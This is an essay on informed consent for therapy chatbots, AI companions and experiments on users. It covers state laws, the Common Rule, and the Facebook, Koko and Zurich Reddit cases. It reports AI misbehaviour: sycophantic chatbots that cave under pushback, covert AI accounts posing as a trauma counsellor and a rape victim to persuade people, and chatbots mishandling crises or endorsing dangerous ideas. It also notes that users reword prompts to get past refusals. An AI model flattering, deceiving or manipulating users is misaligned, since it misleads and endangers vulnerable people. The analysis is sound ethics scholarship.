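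> Alder is software. No therapist reads your messages as you write them, and nobody here is in charge of your care. Alder can miss signs that someone is in danger, and it can't send help. If you might hurt yourself, you can call or text 988 to reach a person, or call 911. The law doesn't protect what you write here the way it protects what you tell a therapist. We keep your messages for a year. Some of our staff can read them, and a court could order us to hand them over. In a trial with 200 adults, people who used an earlier version of Alder for four weeks had fewer symptoms of depression afterwards than people on a waiting list. We don't know whether it works as well as a therapist, how long the benefit lasts or whether it will help you. Instead of using Alder, you could see a therapist, ask a doctor about medication, join a support group, try a self-help book or wait. You can stop at any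 time. Would you like to start, ask a question or leave?

The company can easily write the opening truthfully because it knows whether a therapist reads the messages. The warning about crises is true but uninformative, since human therapists miss signs of danger too. A reasonable patient wants to know how often Alder misses them. The company may know only how Alder handled a set of test messages, and people in trouble write things that testers didn't think of.

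Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues reviewed 101 articles for *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* and found that the most common specific worry about safety was poor handling of crises, which 20 of the articles raised. In one of their examples, a person posing as a child told a mental health chatbot about being raped, and it replied that this showed "how much you care" about connection. A current model would presumably do better, but the company would have to measure its performance again and rewrite the statement each time it changed the model.

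Confidentiality is easier to explain, at least for now, because the company knows who can read the messages today, but it can't promise what a future owner will do. Its advertising can also undercut what it tells users about confidentiality. According to Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, many mental health apps have claimed to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, although the law applies only to healthcare organisations and their business partners and often doesn't cover such apps.

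The sentence about benefit needs the most care. The invented trial loosely resembles a real one that Heinz and colleagues published in 2025, in which 210 adults either used a generative chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Users with depression reported that their symptoms fell by about half on average, much more than in the waiting-list group. This is good evidence that Therabot helped, but weaker evidence about whether a chatbot matches a therapist, because nobody in the comparison group was getting therapy. The research team also monitored the conversations and could step in, so a company that sold the same software without such a team would be selling something the trial didn't test.

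Alternatives are probably the hardest item to state truthfully. A therapist in a small town knows who else practises there and how long the wait is. Alder's maker would have to find that out for every user, and it has no commercial reason to tell someone that a nearby free clinic has an opening. A list of alternatives would also mislead many users, because they can't afford a therapist or find one with room.

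### Consent as a dialogue

Someone using a therapy chatbot may be too distressed to take in even a truthful statement. Ordinary distress makes consent harder, and whether a person in crisis can consent at all is a separate problem. Pendse and colleagues cite research in which distressed people found it harder to take in and reflect on new information, and were quicker to jump to conclusions and to treat what they heard as an instruction. One person in an interview study described ChatGPT's advice as "pure science".

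They argue that mental health care has for this reason come to treat consent as a dialogue rather than a one-off transfer of information. Client and therapist discuss what the client needs and where the limits are, and return to both as treatment goes on. The dialogue may have value in itself, since many people with severe distress have had others make their decisions for them.

For chatbots, they propose a version of role induction. When a user starts asking about mental health, the chatbot would explain what it can offer, how it produces its answers and what its limits are, then ask what kind of support the user wants. It would store the user's preferences and follow them in later conversations. Users could also opt in to a kind of advance directive, describing the signs that they are heading for a crisis and what should happen then, such as a nudge to call a particular friend. Such permission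 is better timed than most because users give it while they are well enough to think about it.

This suits the spreadsheet user much better than a sign-up form, which he would have accepted months before he mentioned his divorce. It would also spare people some unpleasant surprises. In the interview studies that Pendse and colleagues cite, users felt shocked and rejected when a chatbot suddenly refused to discuss a topic, and some reworded their prompts to get around the refusal.

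But they have not tested the proposal, and they point out that fewer than 1% of papers on explaining AI systems check whether people can understand the explanations. The friendliness that leads people to trust a chatbot could also lead them to agree to whatever it suggests. Trust in a therapist carries a similar risk, but therapists answer to a licensing board and don't usually work for a company that tests which wording gets the most people to agree.

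### Professional guidance and state laws

Professional guidance mostly concerns therapists who use AI as a tool. *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation and Disclosure Requirements* (Helms, 2025), a memo for California's licensing board for counsellors and social workers, includes an attachment comparing guidance from five US counselling bodies. All five want counsellors to obtain informed consent for AI, explain what it can and can't do, and let clients decide whether to take part. They also say AI should support counsellors, not replace them. The American Psychological Association addressed the public directly in a November 2025 health advisory, which advises people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy.

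Some state laws require a client's consent when a therapist uses AI, usually to record or transcribe sessions. Others restrict AI therapy itself, and several states have both kinds of law.

| State | Client's consent when a therapist uses AI | Restriction on AI therapy itself |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Written consent before AI helps with a recorded or transcribed session | Nobody may offer therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it |
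| Maine | Consent before AI records a session | Much the same as Illinois |
| Rhode Island | Written consent before a therapist uses AI on a recorded session | Much the same as Illinois |
| Colorado | Written consent before AI records or transcribes a session | A therapist must take part in real time, and nobody may present AI as providing psychotherapy |
| Arizona | Documented consent before any behavioural health service that involves AI, from January 2027 | None in this rule |
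| Vermont | None in this act | Companies may not offer mental health services unless a professional provides them, with an exception for approved studies |
| Nevada | None in this act | Companies may not present AI as a therapist or program it to do a therapist's work |
| Tennessee | None in this act | Companies may not advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional |
| Utah | None in this act | None, but mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell what users type |

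Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, counts every state in the table except Arizona and Utah as banning AI therapy chatbots, but some of these laws are narrower than a ban. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, explain that Tennessee's law covers only what companies claim, and that from July 2027 Idaho and Nebraska will forbid chatbots to claim that they provide professional mental health care. Utah permits mental health chatbots, according to Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey published by an app maker.

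A California bill to restrict AI therapy passed the state's Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and its Senate by 40 to 0, but the governor vetoed it in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

The Illinois act, which Helms reproduces, defines consent strictly. The client must agree in writing to something specific, and the agreement must be explicit, informed, voluntary and revocable. Accepting broad terms of use that mention AI among other things doesn't count, and neither does closing a pop-up. These requirements apply only to licensed therapists, and most chatbot companies would not meet them.

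The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) prohibits therapists from turning clients away for declining AI transcription. A model consent form in Helms's memo, from the association of state counselling boards, offers less protection. It includes a right to decline AI, but with a warning that clients who do so may have to look for care elsewhere, which makes the right of little use to someone who has waited months for an appointment.

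Under the Illinois act, a therapy client in Chicago can refuse a transcription tool that doesn't talk to him, but the act has no consent requirement for a general chatbot he talks to at home about his marriage. It also makes no exception for adults who understand what an AI therapist is and want one anyway. Legislators have treated AI therapy rather like unlicensed surgery, which is unlawful even if the patient consents. That is reasonable if users can't judge the quality of the therapy. It would be harder to defend if trials showed that a particular chatbot worked about as well as a therapist.

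Colorado's act does not apply to self-help and wellness tools that don't diagnose or treat disorders, if they state conspicuously that they are no substitute for clinical care. Woebot's website already carried a similar statement. Companies still may not openly contradict that statement by implying that their chatbot is equivalent to a therapist or that users' data has similar protection. Illinois's law exempts peer support, so it might not cover services such as Koko, which tested AI-written messages on people seeking support from one another.

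### Deadbots as medical devices

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) allows software that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared, if a professional prescribes or recommends it. The philosopher Nora Freya Lindemann proposed a similar approach to deadbots in 2022. She argued that ethicists had focused on the dignity of the dead and neglected bereaved users, who might come to depend on a deadbot or find that it disrupts their grieving. She therefore wanted regulators to classify deadbots as medical devices, which would require testing and allow a professional to supervise their use.

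Her proposal would bring back the clinician, who is missing from most of the chatbot table. A clinician who prescribed a deadbot to a widow with prolonged grief disorder could explain the risks, suggest alternatives and ask a month later how she was getting on. The widow would also have some assurance, which no consent statement can give her, that the product had passed a test.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, who wrote the story of Henry and his children, reply that the classification is too narrow. It suits a product that treats grief, but people make deadbots for other reasons. Henry wanted his grandchildren to know him, and neither they nor Simon has a disorder to treat. A medical licence for the deadbot would not by itself have stopped the emails. Companies could also avoid the classification by changing how they describe their products. US regulators look largely at a product's intended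 use, so a company that sold "memories" instead of help with grief might escape it, much as mental health apps have called themselves wellness products.

The proposal's narrow scope is a reason not to rely on it alone, but only a weak objection to applying it where it fits. A company that advertises its deadbot as a way to recover from bereavement is making a medical claim, and regulators could ask it for medical evidence.

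### The case against strict consent

Every safeguard discussed so far makes it a little harder to start talking, and some people who turn to chatbots have nobody else to talk to. A woman who can't sleep, can't afford a therapist and is ashamed to ring a helpline might close an app that first shows her six paragraphs about courts and waiting-list trials, and the consent statement will have harmed her if the chatbot would have helped.

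Pendse and colleagues take this risk seriously. In the studies they cite, people mainly turned to chatbots when they were very distressed and could not find or afford other support, and they valued how easy it was to begin. Research on other kinds of care, online and offline, has found that more people drop out when services add barriers. None of this shows how many people a consent screen would deter from using a chatbot. Pendse and colleagues suggest testing new design features for this effect, with questionnaires on whether people still find the support acceptable and feel more in control of it.

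Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* reports that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers for the number of patients. Padilla supports restricting AI therapy and sponsored the bill that the governor vetoed, but his figure also shows how many people a restriction could leave without care. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon argue that the right to withdraw is worth less to someone who has no other care to go to.

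A patient with only one available treatment can still consent to it, since she can understand it and accept it. Arguably, she needs the truth about its limits more than other people do, because nobody else will be there to catch its mistakes. Deterring people from using a chatbot is not always a loss. Someone who learns that a chatbot may miss signs of danger, and calls a friend instead, has used the information well.

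The objection is strongest against putting every disclosure before the first message. A therapist doesn't recite every risk to a client who arrives in tears, and a chatbot could likewise begin with two sentences, saying that it is software and how to reach a person in an emergency. It would have to explain confidentiality soon afterwards, before the user says anything she might regret. The evidence and the alternatives could wait until she is calmer or comes back for a second conversation. Some people would stop before then, having used the chatbot without giving informed consent in the full medical sense. That seems acceptable for a single conversation on a bad night, but it is harder to accept for someone who has used the chatbot as her therapist for six months.

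## Experiments on users and the research-ethics model of consent

Researchers ask for consent before using people to learn something, and they work under different rules from therapists, who ask for consent before treating people. In the United States, the main research rules are in the Common Rule, a policy on human subjects that many federal agencies share. A company that tests a more affectionate AI companion on half its users is doing something very like research, but it rarely has to follow these rules.

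### What the Common Rule requires

Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), researchers must normally obtain a person's consent before involving her in a study. They have to use language she can understand, give her a chance to discuss the study and keep pressure on her to a minimum. The consent form must begin with a short account of the main reasons for and against taking part. It must also cover these points, where they apply:

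- that this is research, what it is for, how long it lasts and what will happen
- the foreseeable risks, and the likely benefits to her or to others
- any other treatment that might suit her better
- how confidential her records will be, and whether researchers may reuse her data
- in riskier studies, what help is available if she comes to harm
- whom to contact with questions
- that she can refuse, or stop at any time, without penalty

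A research consent form may not ask a participant to give up legal rights or release the researchers from liability for negligence. That rule alone would disqualify many companies' terms of service as consent forms. Where appropriate, researchers must also promise to tell participants about new findings that might make them want to leave the study.

An institutional review board, which is a committee that vets studies in advance, may waive consent if it finds that the study meets all of these conditions:

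1. **Minimal risk.** The likely harm is no greater than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
2. **Impracticability.** The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
3. **Identifiable data.** If the study uses data that identify people, it could not practicably use anonymous data instead.
4. **Rights and welfare.** The waiver will not adversely affect the participants' rights or welfare.
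5. **Debriefing.** Whenever appropriate, participants will get the relevant information afterwards.

The FDA has adopted matching criteria for minimal-risk clinical investigations, which could matter to a company testing a therapy chatbot as a medical device.

### Why most company testing falls outside the rule

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). It therefore usually doesn't cover tests that a company funds itself. The rule also keeps the Belmont Report's definition of research, which may not include tests meant only to improve a product.

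The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) gives the example of Google, which once ran 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that got the most clicks. Nobody would want a consent form for that, but exempting companies that keep their results private also exempts one that secretly tests how to manipulate its users' emotions. If that company publishes its results, it invites criticism, even though the public learns something. A companion company that tests which personality keeps lonely people talking therefore has a good reason to keep its findings secret.

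### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread through posts. Software classified posts as positive or negative based on whether they contained particular words. Facebook then hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Each time a person loaded the feed, each post of the targeted kind had between a 10% and 90% chance of being hidden. For two control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random.

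Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts then wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse.

Facebook did not ask these users for permission. The researchers wrote that everyone had agreed to Facebook's data policy before opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". Cornell University, where two of them worked at the time, decided that its programme for protecting research subjects did not cover the study because Facebook had run it for internal purposes.

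*Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) recounts that both Facebook and the lead researcher apologised after a public outcry. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma (2014), the editor of the journal that published the study, accepted that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but was concerned that its practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. Scholars also disagree about the study. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* cites one who considers it acceptable and wants more like it, and another who opposes that.

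### Koko's AI-assisted support messages

In October 2022, the peer support service Koko let its anonymous volunteers use OpenAI's GPT-3 to draft replies, which they could then edit, send or reject, co-founder Rob Morris told Gizmodo. About 4,000 people received messages written at least partly by AI, according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023).

Morris announced the results in January 2023 in a Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*. He wrote that Koko had used the method on about 30,000 messages. People rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those volunteers wrote alone, and response times fell by half. But according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Mental Health Startup Criticized for AI Use*, he added that the support stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write it, because "simulated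 empathy feels weird".

Accounts differ on what the recipients knew. Edwards reported in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Koko had not told them first. Morris replied that Koko explained the arrangement when people signed up, and that each AI-assisted message was labeled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", according to Gizmodo. The volunteers knew, since they pressed the button. Morris believed the experiment was exempt from consent requirements.

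### The University of Zurich's covert comments on Reddit

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, which has nearly four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who is persuaded awards the commenter a symbol called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to comment on 1,061 posts without telling anyone.

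*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the method. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies and another model picked the winner in a knockout tournament. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of this method. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also got the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas.

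The generic comments won deltas 17% of the time, the personalised ones 18% and the third kind 9%, against 3% for ordinary commenters. These figures suggest the AI was persuasive, but the comparison is rough. Posters later deleted more than half of the 1,061 posts, which left 478 to analyse, and the researchers compared the AI with whoever happened to comment.

The forum's moderators, who told members about the experiment in April 2025, said the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm.

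A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan, called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow Reddit's rules, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The forum's rules banned AI comments. The committee's advice was not binding, and the university says the lead researcher had left before the study began. The university first issued a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. It later said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers apologised.

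### Whether a board could have waived consent

The Common Rule did not bind Facebook and would not ordinarily apply to a Swiss study or a company's own test, but its waiver criteria are a reasonable way to judge all three.

Facebook has the best case on risk. The average effect was tiny, and its algorithm hides posts from everybody every day. But the study selected people at random from those who used Facebook in English, so it must have included some who were already depressed, and a tiny average effect can't show how they fared. Koko's recipients had come for help with problems that included depression, so a bad reply could do more damage, although a volunteer approved every reply.

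The Zurich study did worst. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons (*The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, 2025) that the fake trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. This seems right, and checking the wording of each comment wouldn't have solved the problem, because even a kind and sensible comment from an invented rape survivor can lead a real survivor to tell her story.

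The Zurich researchers' best argument is that consent was impracticable. If each comment had carried an AI label, they would have measured how people respond to labelled AI, which is a different question. But they had other options. Swissinfo describes a common compromise in misinformation research, in which people know they are in a study but not exactly what it is about. The researchers could also have approached the moderators, who say they gladly help researchers who ask first. They may have expected a refusal, but if an expected refusal made consent impracticable, ethics boards could waive consent in the cases where people would object most.

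Facebook could have invited users to join occasional experiments on their feeds without saying which posts it would hide. The volunteers might not have been typical users, which would have weakened the study but not made it impossible. If Morris's account is right, Koko informed people at sign-up and labelled every message, so it could also have asked them whether they wanted to take part.

The Zurich researchers also did badly at respecting people's rights and handling their data. The forum banned AI comments, which gave members a specific reason to believe they were talking to people. Guessing a stranger's ethnicity and politics from her old posts was a further intrusion, and it gained the researchers almost nothing, since the personalised comments did about as well as the generic ones. The judgment on Koko depends on whether the recipients really saw the notes. Facebook told its users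 nothing false, and its software counted words without showing the researchers any text.

All three experiments could have included a proper debriefing. Facebook could easily have messaged every participant, but the published paper mentions no debriefing. Morris described the experiment in a Twitter thread, which would not necessarily have reached the 4,000 recipients. The Zurich researchers had planned to inform the forum at the end. Hurst would also have let each person withdraw their data.

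A board could therefore reasonably have waived consent for Facebook's experiment if Facebook had agreed to debrief people. It should have required Koko to ask for consent, and rejected the Zurich study in the form it took. Hurst is a little more lenient about Zurich. She says she would have required a debriefing and the moderators' permission, much as a researcher asks a school before studying its pupils, but might not have foreseen the false identities.

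Her comparison with a school covers a harm that individual consent misses, since a forum's members can lose trust in one another even if the AI never replied to them personally. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* points out that researchers acting in good faith, with an ethics committee's approval, may still struggle to protect users' rights.

### The same conversation with and without a form

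For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran a much more conventional experiment at Duke University, with an ethics board's approval. They recruited 200 people online to talk with a chatbot about content moderation on social media, the four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each conversation lasted up to seven exchanges. Participants read a consent form explaining the study and had to agree before they began.

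Naveed and Fain studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the same model. One put accuracy first, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and a baseline version had no special instructions. In separate tests, they repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. Under this pressure, the baseline was about 60% accurate, the accurate version 82%, and the most sycophantic version 9%. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions.

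Suppose Dana takes part and gets the baseline. That evening, her neighbour Carl argues about plastic bags with a chatbot that runs on the same model. His conversation is much like hers, and the chatbot has the same tendency to agree with him, but nobody has shown him a consent form. He may also go on talking to it for years, whereas Dana will stop after three short chats. If the form were only meant to protect people from risk, Carl would seem to need it more.

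The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that when people have little experience of a technology, nobody can know all its risks before it is in use, so introducing it into society is itself an experiment and should meet ethical conditions like those for research. Companion chatbots fit this description fairly well, because much of what we know about their effects comes from people who were already using them, as in the study of ChatGPT users by OpenAI and MIT.

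Van de Poel wants people to be informed about the experiment, able to withdraw from it, and given a say in how it is run, with approval from democratically legitimate bodies. He doesn't conclude that every user must sign a consent form, because many people affected by a new technology never use it, and one person can't avoid its effects by refusing it.

An obvious reply is that researchers need Dana's consent because she is working for them. Hurst describes taking part in a study as providing a service, and the agencies that revised the Common Rule wrote in the Federal Register (2017) that research subjects may have to give their time and assume risk to advance research. Naveed and Fain could have given Dana the most sycophantic version, which would have been useful to them but a poor choice for her. Carl is talking to the chatbot for his own reasons and can choose whichever one he likes.

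This reply convincingly explains why Carl doesn't need a research form for ordinary conversations, but it doesn't apply once the company starts experimenting on him. If the company secretly gives Carl a more flattering version for a month to see whether he talks more, it is using him in much the way that Naveed and Fain used Dana, except that Dana agreed. The company might say it only wants to improve his experience. That would be more believable if it measured whether he was better off as well as how long he stayed.

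The reply also leaves untouched Carl's claim to know about the risks, such as the chatbot's tendency to give way when he pushes back.

It would be sensible to require consent for tests that deliberately vary something likely to affect users' emotions, beliefs or attachment, but not for tests of button colours. The Common Rule is a useful model. It exempts some brief, harmless behavioural experiments from most of its requirements, but only if the adults taking part agree beforehand. If the researchers plan to mislead participants, the participants must agree to that too. A company could likewise ask Carl once whether it may sometimes test different personalities on him without saying which or when, and leave him out if he says no.

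### What the consent forms for AI trials contain

Requiring a consent form doesn't guarantee that it will be good. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (Su, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined the consent documents of 114 trials involving AI on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. Few of the trials tested chatbots. Most that named a type of AI used machine learning or deep learning, and only two named a large language model.

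In 66 of the 114 trials (58%), the documents did not disclose the type of AI or its intended use, although the registry entries often did. Twenty-one mentioned no risks. Only 16 took about ten minutes or less to read and were written at or below roughly a first-year college level. The documents for riskier trials were no easier to read than the rest. Thirteen included a picture or diagram, and only one of those explained what the AI did.

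All 114 documents gave participants the right to withdraw, but 51 didn't explain what would then happen to their data. Of the rest, 30 said the researchers would destroy the data, 29 said they would keep using what they had already collected, and only four let participants choose.

Su and colleagues propose minimum requirements for consent. Researchers would state what kind of AI they are using, what it does, how far it acts on its own and how the participant's care will differ from normal. They would give risks as much prominence as benefits, admit what is unknown and avoid encouraging the therapeutic misconception. The consent document would have at most 15,000 characters and include at least one visual aid that the researchers had tested for comprehension. Participants would get a choice about their data if they withdrew, updates if the AI changed, and several ways to ask questions.

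These seem like good rules, though the evidence behind them is limited. Su and colleagues studied documents in a registry, which may differ from what patients saw, and didn't test whether anyone understood the documents. Four experts rated the proposals and gave readability the lowest average score. The length limit would need to be far lower for chatbots. Ten minutes of reading is reasonable before a clinical trial, but hardly anyone would read for that long before asking a chatbot about plastic bags.

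### Comparing the medical and research models

| | Medical model | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The clinician who will provide the treatment | The researcher who will run the study |
| What they disclose | The treatment's purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives, adapted to the patient | Similar facts, plus the purpose of the research, the use of data and whom to contact |
| Who reviews | Usually nobody beforehand, though licensing boards and courts can act afterwards | A board of at least five people, including a non-scientist and an outsider, before the study begins |
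| How withdrawal works | The patient can stop, and the clinician explains the consequences and other options | The participant can leave without penalty or loss of benefits she is otherwise entitled to |

Independent review carries over to consumer chatbots better than any other feature of the research model. It takes none of the user's time, and a board can question an experiment that users would never have noticed. The Common Rule bars board members from voting on projects in which they have a conflicting interest, so a committee of the company's product managers would not qualify. A committee whose advice the company could ignore would also be inadequate, as the Zurich case shows.

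Companies could also easily adopt the short opening summary, the duty to pass on new findings and the debriefing, because they can already message all their users. Passing on new findings would be especially useful for AI companions, whose risks may become clear only after long use.

The personal side of the medical model of consent is harder to reproduce without a clinician. A chatbot that took over the clinician's role would be asking for permission on behalf of the company that built it. Researchers have a similar conflict of interest when they recruit participants, which is one reason to have someone else check the consent form.

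The right to withdraw needs the most adjustment. Dana can leave the Duke study and be no worse off than before she joined, but someone who has talked to the same companion for a year may be able to leave an experiment only by giving up the companion. For her to be as free to withdraw as Dana, the company has to let her leave the experiment and go back to the version of the companion she had before.

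## Whether telling people what the system is gives them understanding

Therapists and researchers must disclose the facts and make sure the person understands them. Many laws on companion chatbots focus on disclosing one fact, that the user is talking to an AI.

### Four things a user might need to know

Suppose Marta, who lives alone, pays for a companion app called Wren. (Both are invented.) To understand what she has signed up for, she would need to know at least four things: that Wren is an AI and no person writes its messages; that it has limits and may be unable to get her help in an emergency; that its maker has commercial aims, which may shape what Wren writes; and that talking to it every day for a year may change her.

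Marta can know that Wren is an AI without knowing how the service is run, because companion chatbot services differ. When a user mentions suicide, one service might alert a member of staff, while another only displays a phone number. A service might be funded by subscriptions or by advertising.

A sympathetic reply is also poor evidence of what a chatbot can do. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that people with mental illness may not realise that a chatbot can't care for them in a crisis.

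Commercial aims are sometimes easy to spot. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) each used the free version of Replika for about two weeks and kept a diary. When the chatbot offered to send a picture, one of them chose a friendly selfie and received a blurred romantic one with an invitation to upgrade. Marta would have more trouble noticing an advertisement that Wren worked into a chat about her weekend. Figueroa (2026) argues in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* that the law should prohibit such undisclosed promotion, because people who think they are confiding in a companion don't expect it to sell them things.

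Flattery is even harder to notice. According to *Technological folie à deux*, users typically underestimate how strongly chatbots tend to agree with them. A company may not have planned this tendency, but it benefits if users come back because of it.

The effects of long-term use are the least certain. *Tool or Companion?* argues that simulated empathy and constant validation may gradually change how people see themselves and others, and where they turn for support, but it presents some of these mechanisms as hypotheses. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which suggests that chatbot conversations may leave people lonelier.

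### Attachment to systems that people know are artificial

In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that kept a conversation going with open-ended prompts such as "Tell me more about that." Figueroa recounts that Weizenbaum was surprised when his secretary, who knew ELIZA was only a program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. People's tendency to attribute empathy or feelings to a machine, even when they know it is a machine, is now called the ELIZA effect.

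The anecdote is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because the secretary may just have wanted privacy for what she was typing, as people do when they write in a diary, without thinking that anything was listening.

Better evidence comes from experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues in the 1990s. People treated two voices from one computer as two individuals, and the same voice on two computers as one individual, even though they knew they were dealing with machines. In *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2023) explain that people seem to apply social habits to computers mindlessly, even when they hold no beliefs that would justify it. If so, people aren't mistaking the computer for a person when they do this, and telling them it is a machine doesn't correct a false belief.

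Expertise doesn't seem to remove the habit of looking for intent in what a chatbot writes. Monti and colleagues all knew how language models work and believed that Replika wrote without intent, but they caught themselves looking for it anyway. When the chatbot vehemently endorsed some dangerous ideas, one of them briefly wondered whether it was being sarcastic. The evidence is three people's diaries, but few disclosures could make users as well informed as these three.

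*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) analyzed posts about Character.AI and found that about a fifth of them (4,432) described emotional attachment. People who post about a chatbot are probably more attached to it than those who don't, so this figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate for all users.

People who become attached to an AI system don't necessarily misunderstand what it is. Marta could be very fond of Wren and know exactly what it is, much as a reader can grieve for a character they know is fictional. Informed consent requires her to understand what she is agreeing to, and her fondness doesn't prevent that. But if people become attached whether or not they know the facts, a company can't rely on disclosure to prevent it.

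### What a label changes

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI label affects the start of a relationship. University students took turns with an unseen partner answering increasingly personal questions for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers, all collected in advance, came from either real students or a language model playing fictional ones. In the part of the research that tested labels, the researchers told each of 334 participants either that their partner was human or that it was an AI, and for some participants this was false.

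Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, with more overlap meaning more closeness. Those who believed their partner was human averaged 4.17, and those who believed it was an AI averaged 3.72. Whether the answers came from a human or a model made no significant difference. The AI label reduced closeness a little, but people who saw it still felt about one point closer to their partner by the end of the conversation, compared with 1.2 points for the others.

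This is good evidence that a label has some effect but doesn't prevent closeness. It is weaker evidence about Marta after a year with Wren, because the researchers excluded people with mental health problems and used prewritten answers that couldn't be adapted to what participants said.

Evidence on warnings about accuracy is weaker. In *The Transparency Trap*, an exploratory study by a school student, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs of advice that had a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer in small or bold type at the end, or no disclaimer. Placement didn't significantly affect how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But they reported an average influence of 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, against 3.40 for the bold one, so the question can't have measured influence very well.

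Some of Todkar's participants took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits, which increased their confidence in it. In discussing European rules, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly argues that telling users a system is an AI may deepen their trust in it. It also cites evidence that some people ignore the label and still believe they are talking to a human.

It can be reasonable to trust a system more because it admits its limits. But Marta would be making a mistake if she concluded that because Wren was honest about being software, it must also be right about her medication.

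### Repeated reminders

New York requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users at least once every three hours that no human is replying and that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion" (Higley, 2026, *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm*). The idea is that people will depend on a chatbot less if they remember what it is.

The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute the value of reminding users that a chatbot isn't human. Their opinion paper is summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point to several studies in which people who had relationships with chatbots already knew that they weren't human. Such people may confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who could judge them or gossip about them, and confiding tends to strengthen attachment.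 A reminder could therefore encourage the dependence it is supposed to prevent.

Reminders might also hurt users who draw comfort from a companion and are sad that it is artificial, and could make someone isolated feel more alone. In the Character.AI posts, one user knew the chatbot was not real but became distressed because its claims to be real had made them want it to be. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that reminders could lead a few users to think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They mention a young person whose last message expressed such a wish, but that doesn't show that a reminder caused it.

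Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument is plausible, but it draws on research about attachment and confiding, and they don't report a trial of reminders. They ask for research on the wording and timing of reminders, which are in dispute. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may do the most harm when someone has come to the chatbot because she is lonely.

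A company could settle some of this by randomly assigning different reminders to users who had agreed to take part, then measuring their distress and dependence. One reminder worth testing would omit that the companion is an AI, since users already know that. After three hours, Marta might learn more from being told that Wren can't call anyone for her, or that the company earns more when she stays.

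### Revealing a chatbot's strategy in stages

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, studied what happens when people learn what has shaped a chatbot's replies. They built a companion called Day, and 22 adults chatted with it for an average of 3.4 hours each over about a month. Participants knew from the consent form that Day was an AI, although the researchers had instructed it to present itself as human. Participants didn't know that Day followed one of two strategies. It either pursued a topic in depth, even if the person tried to deflect it, or got "bored" and changed the subject.

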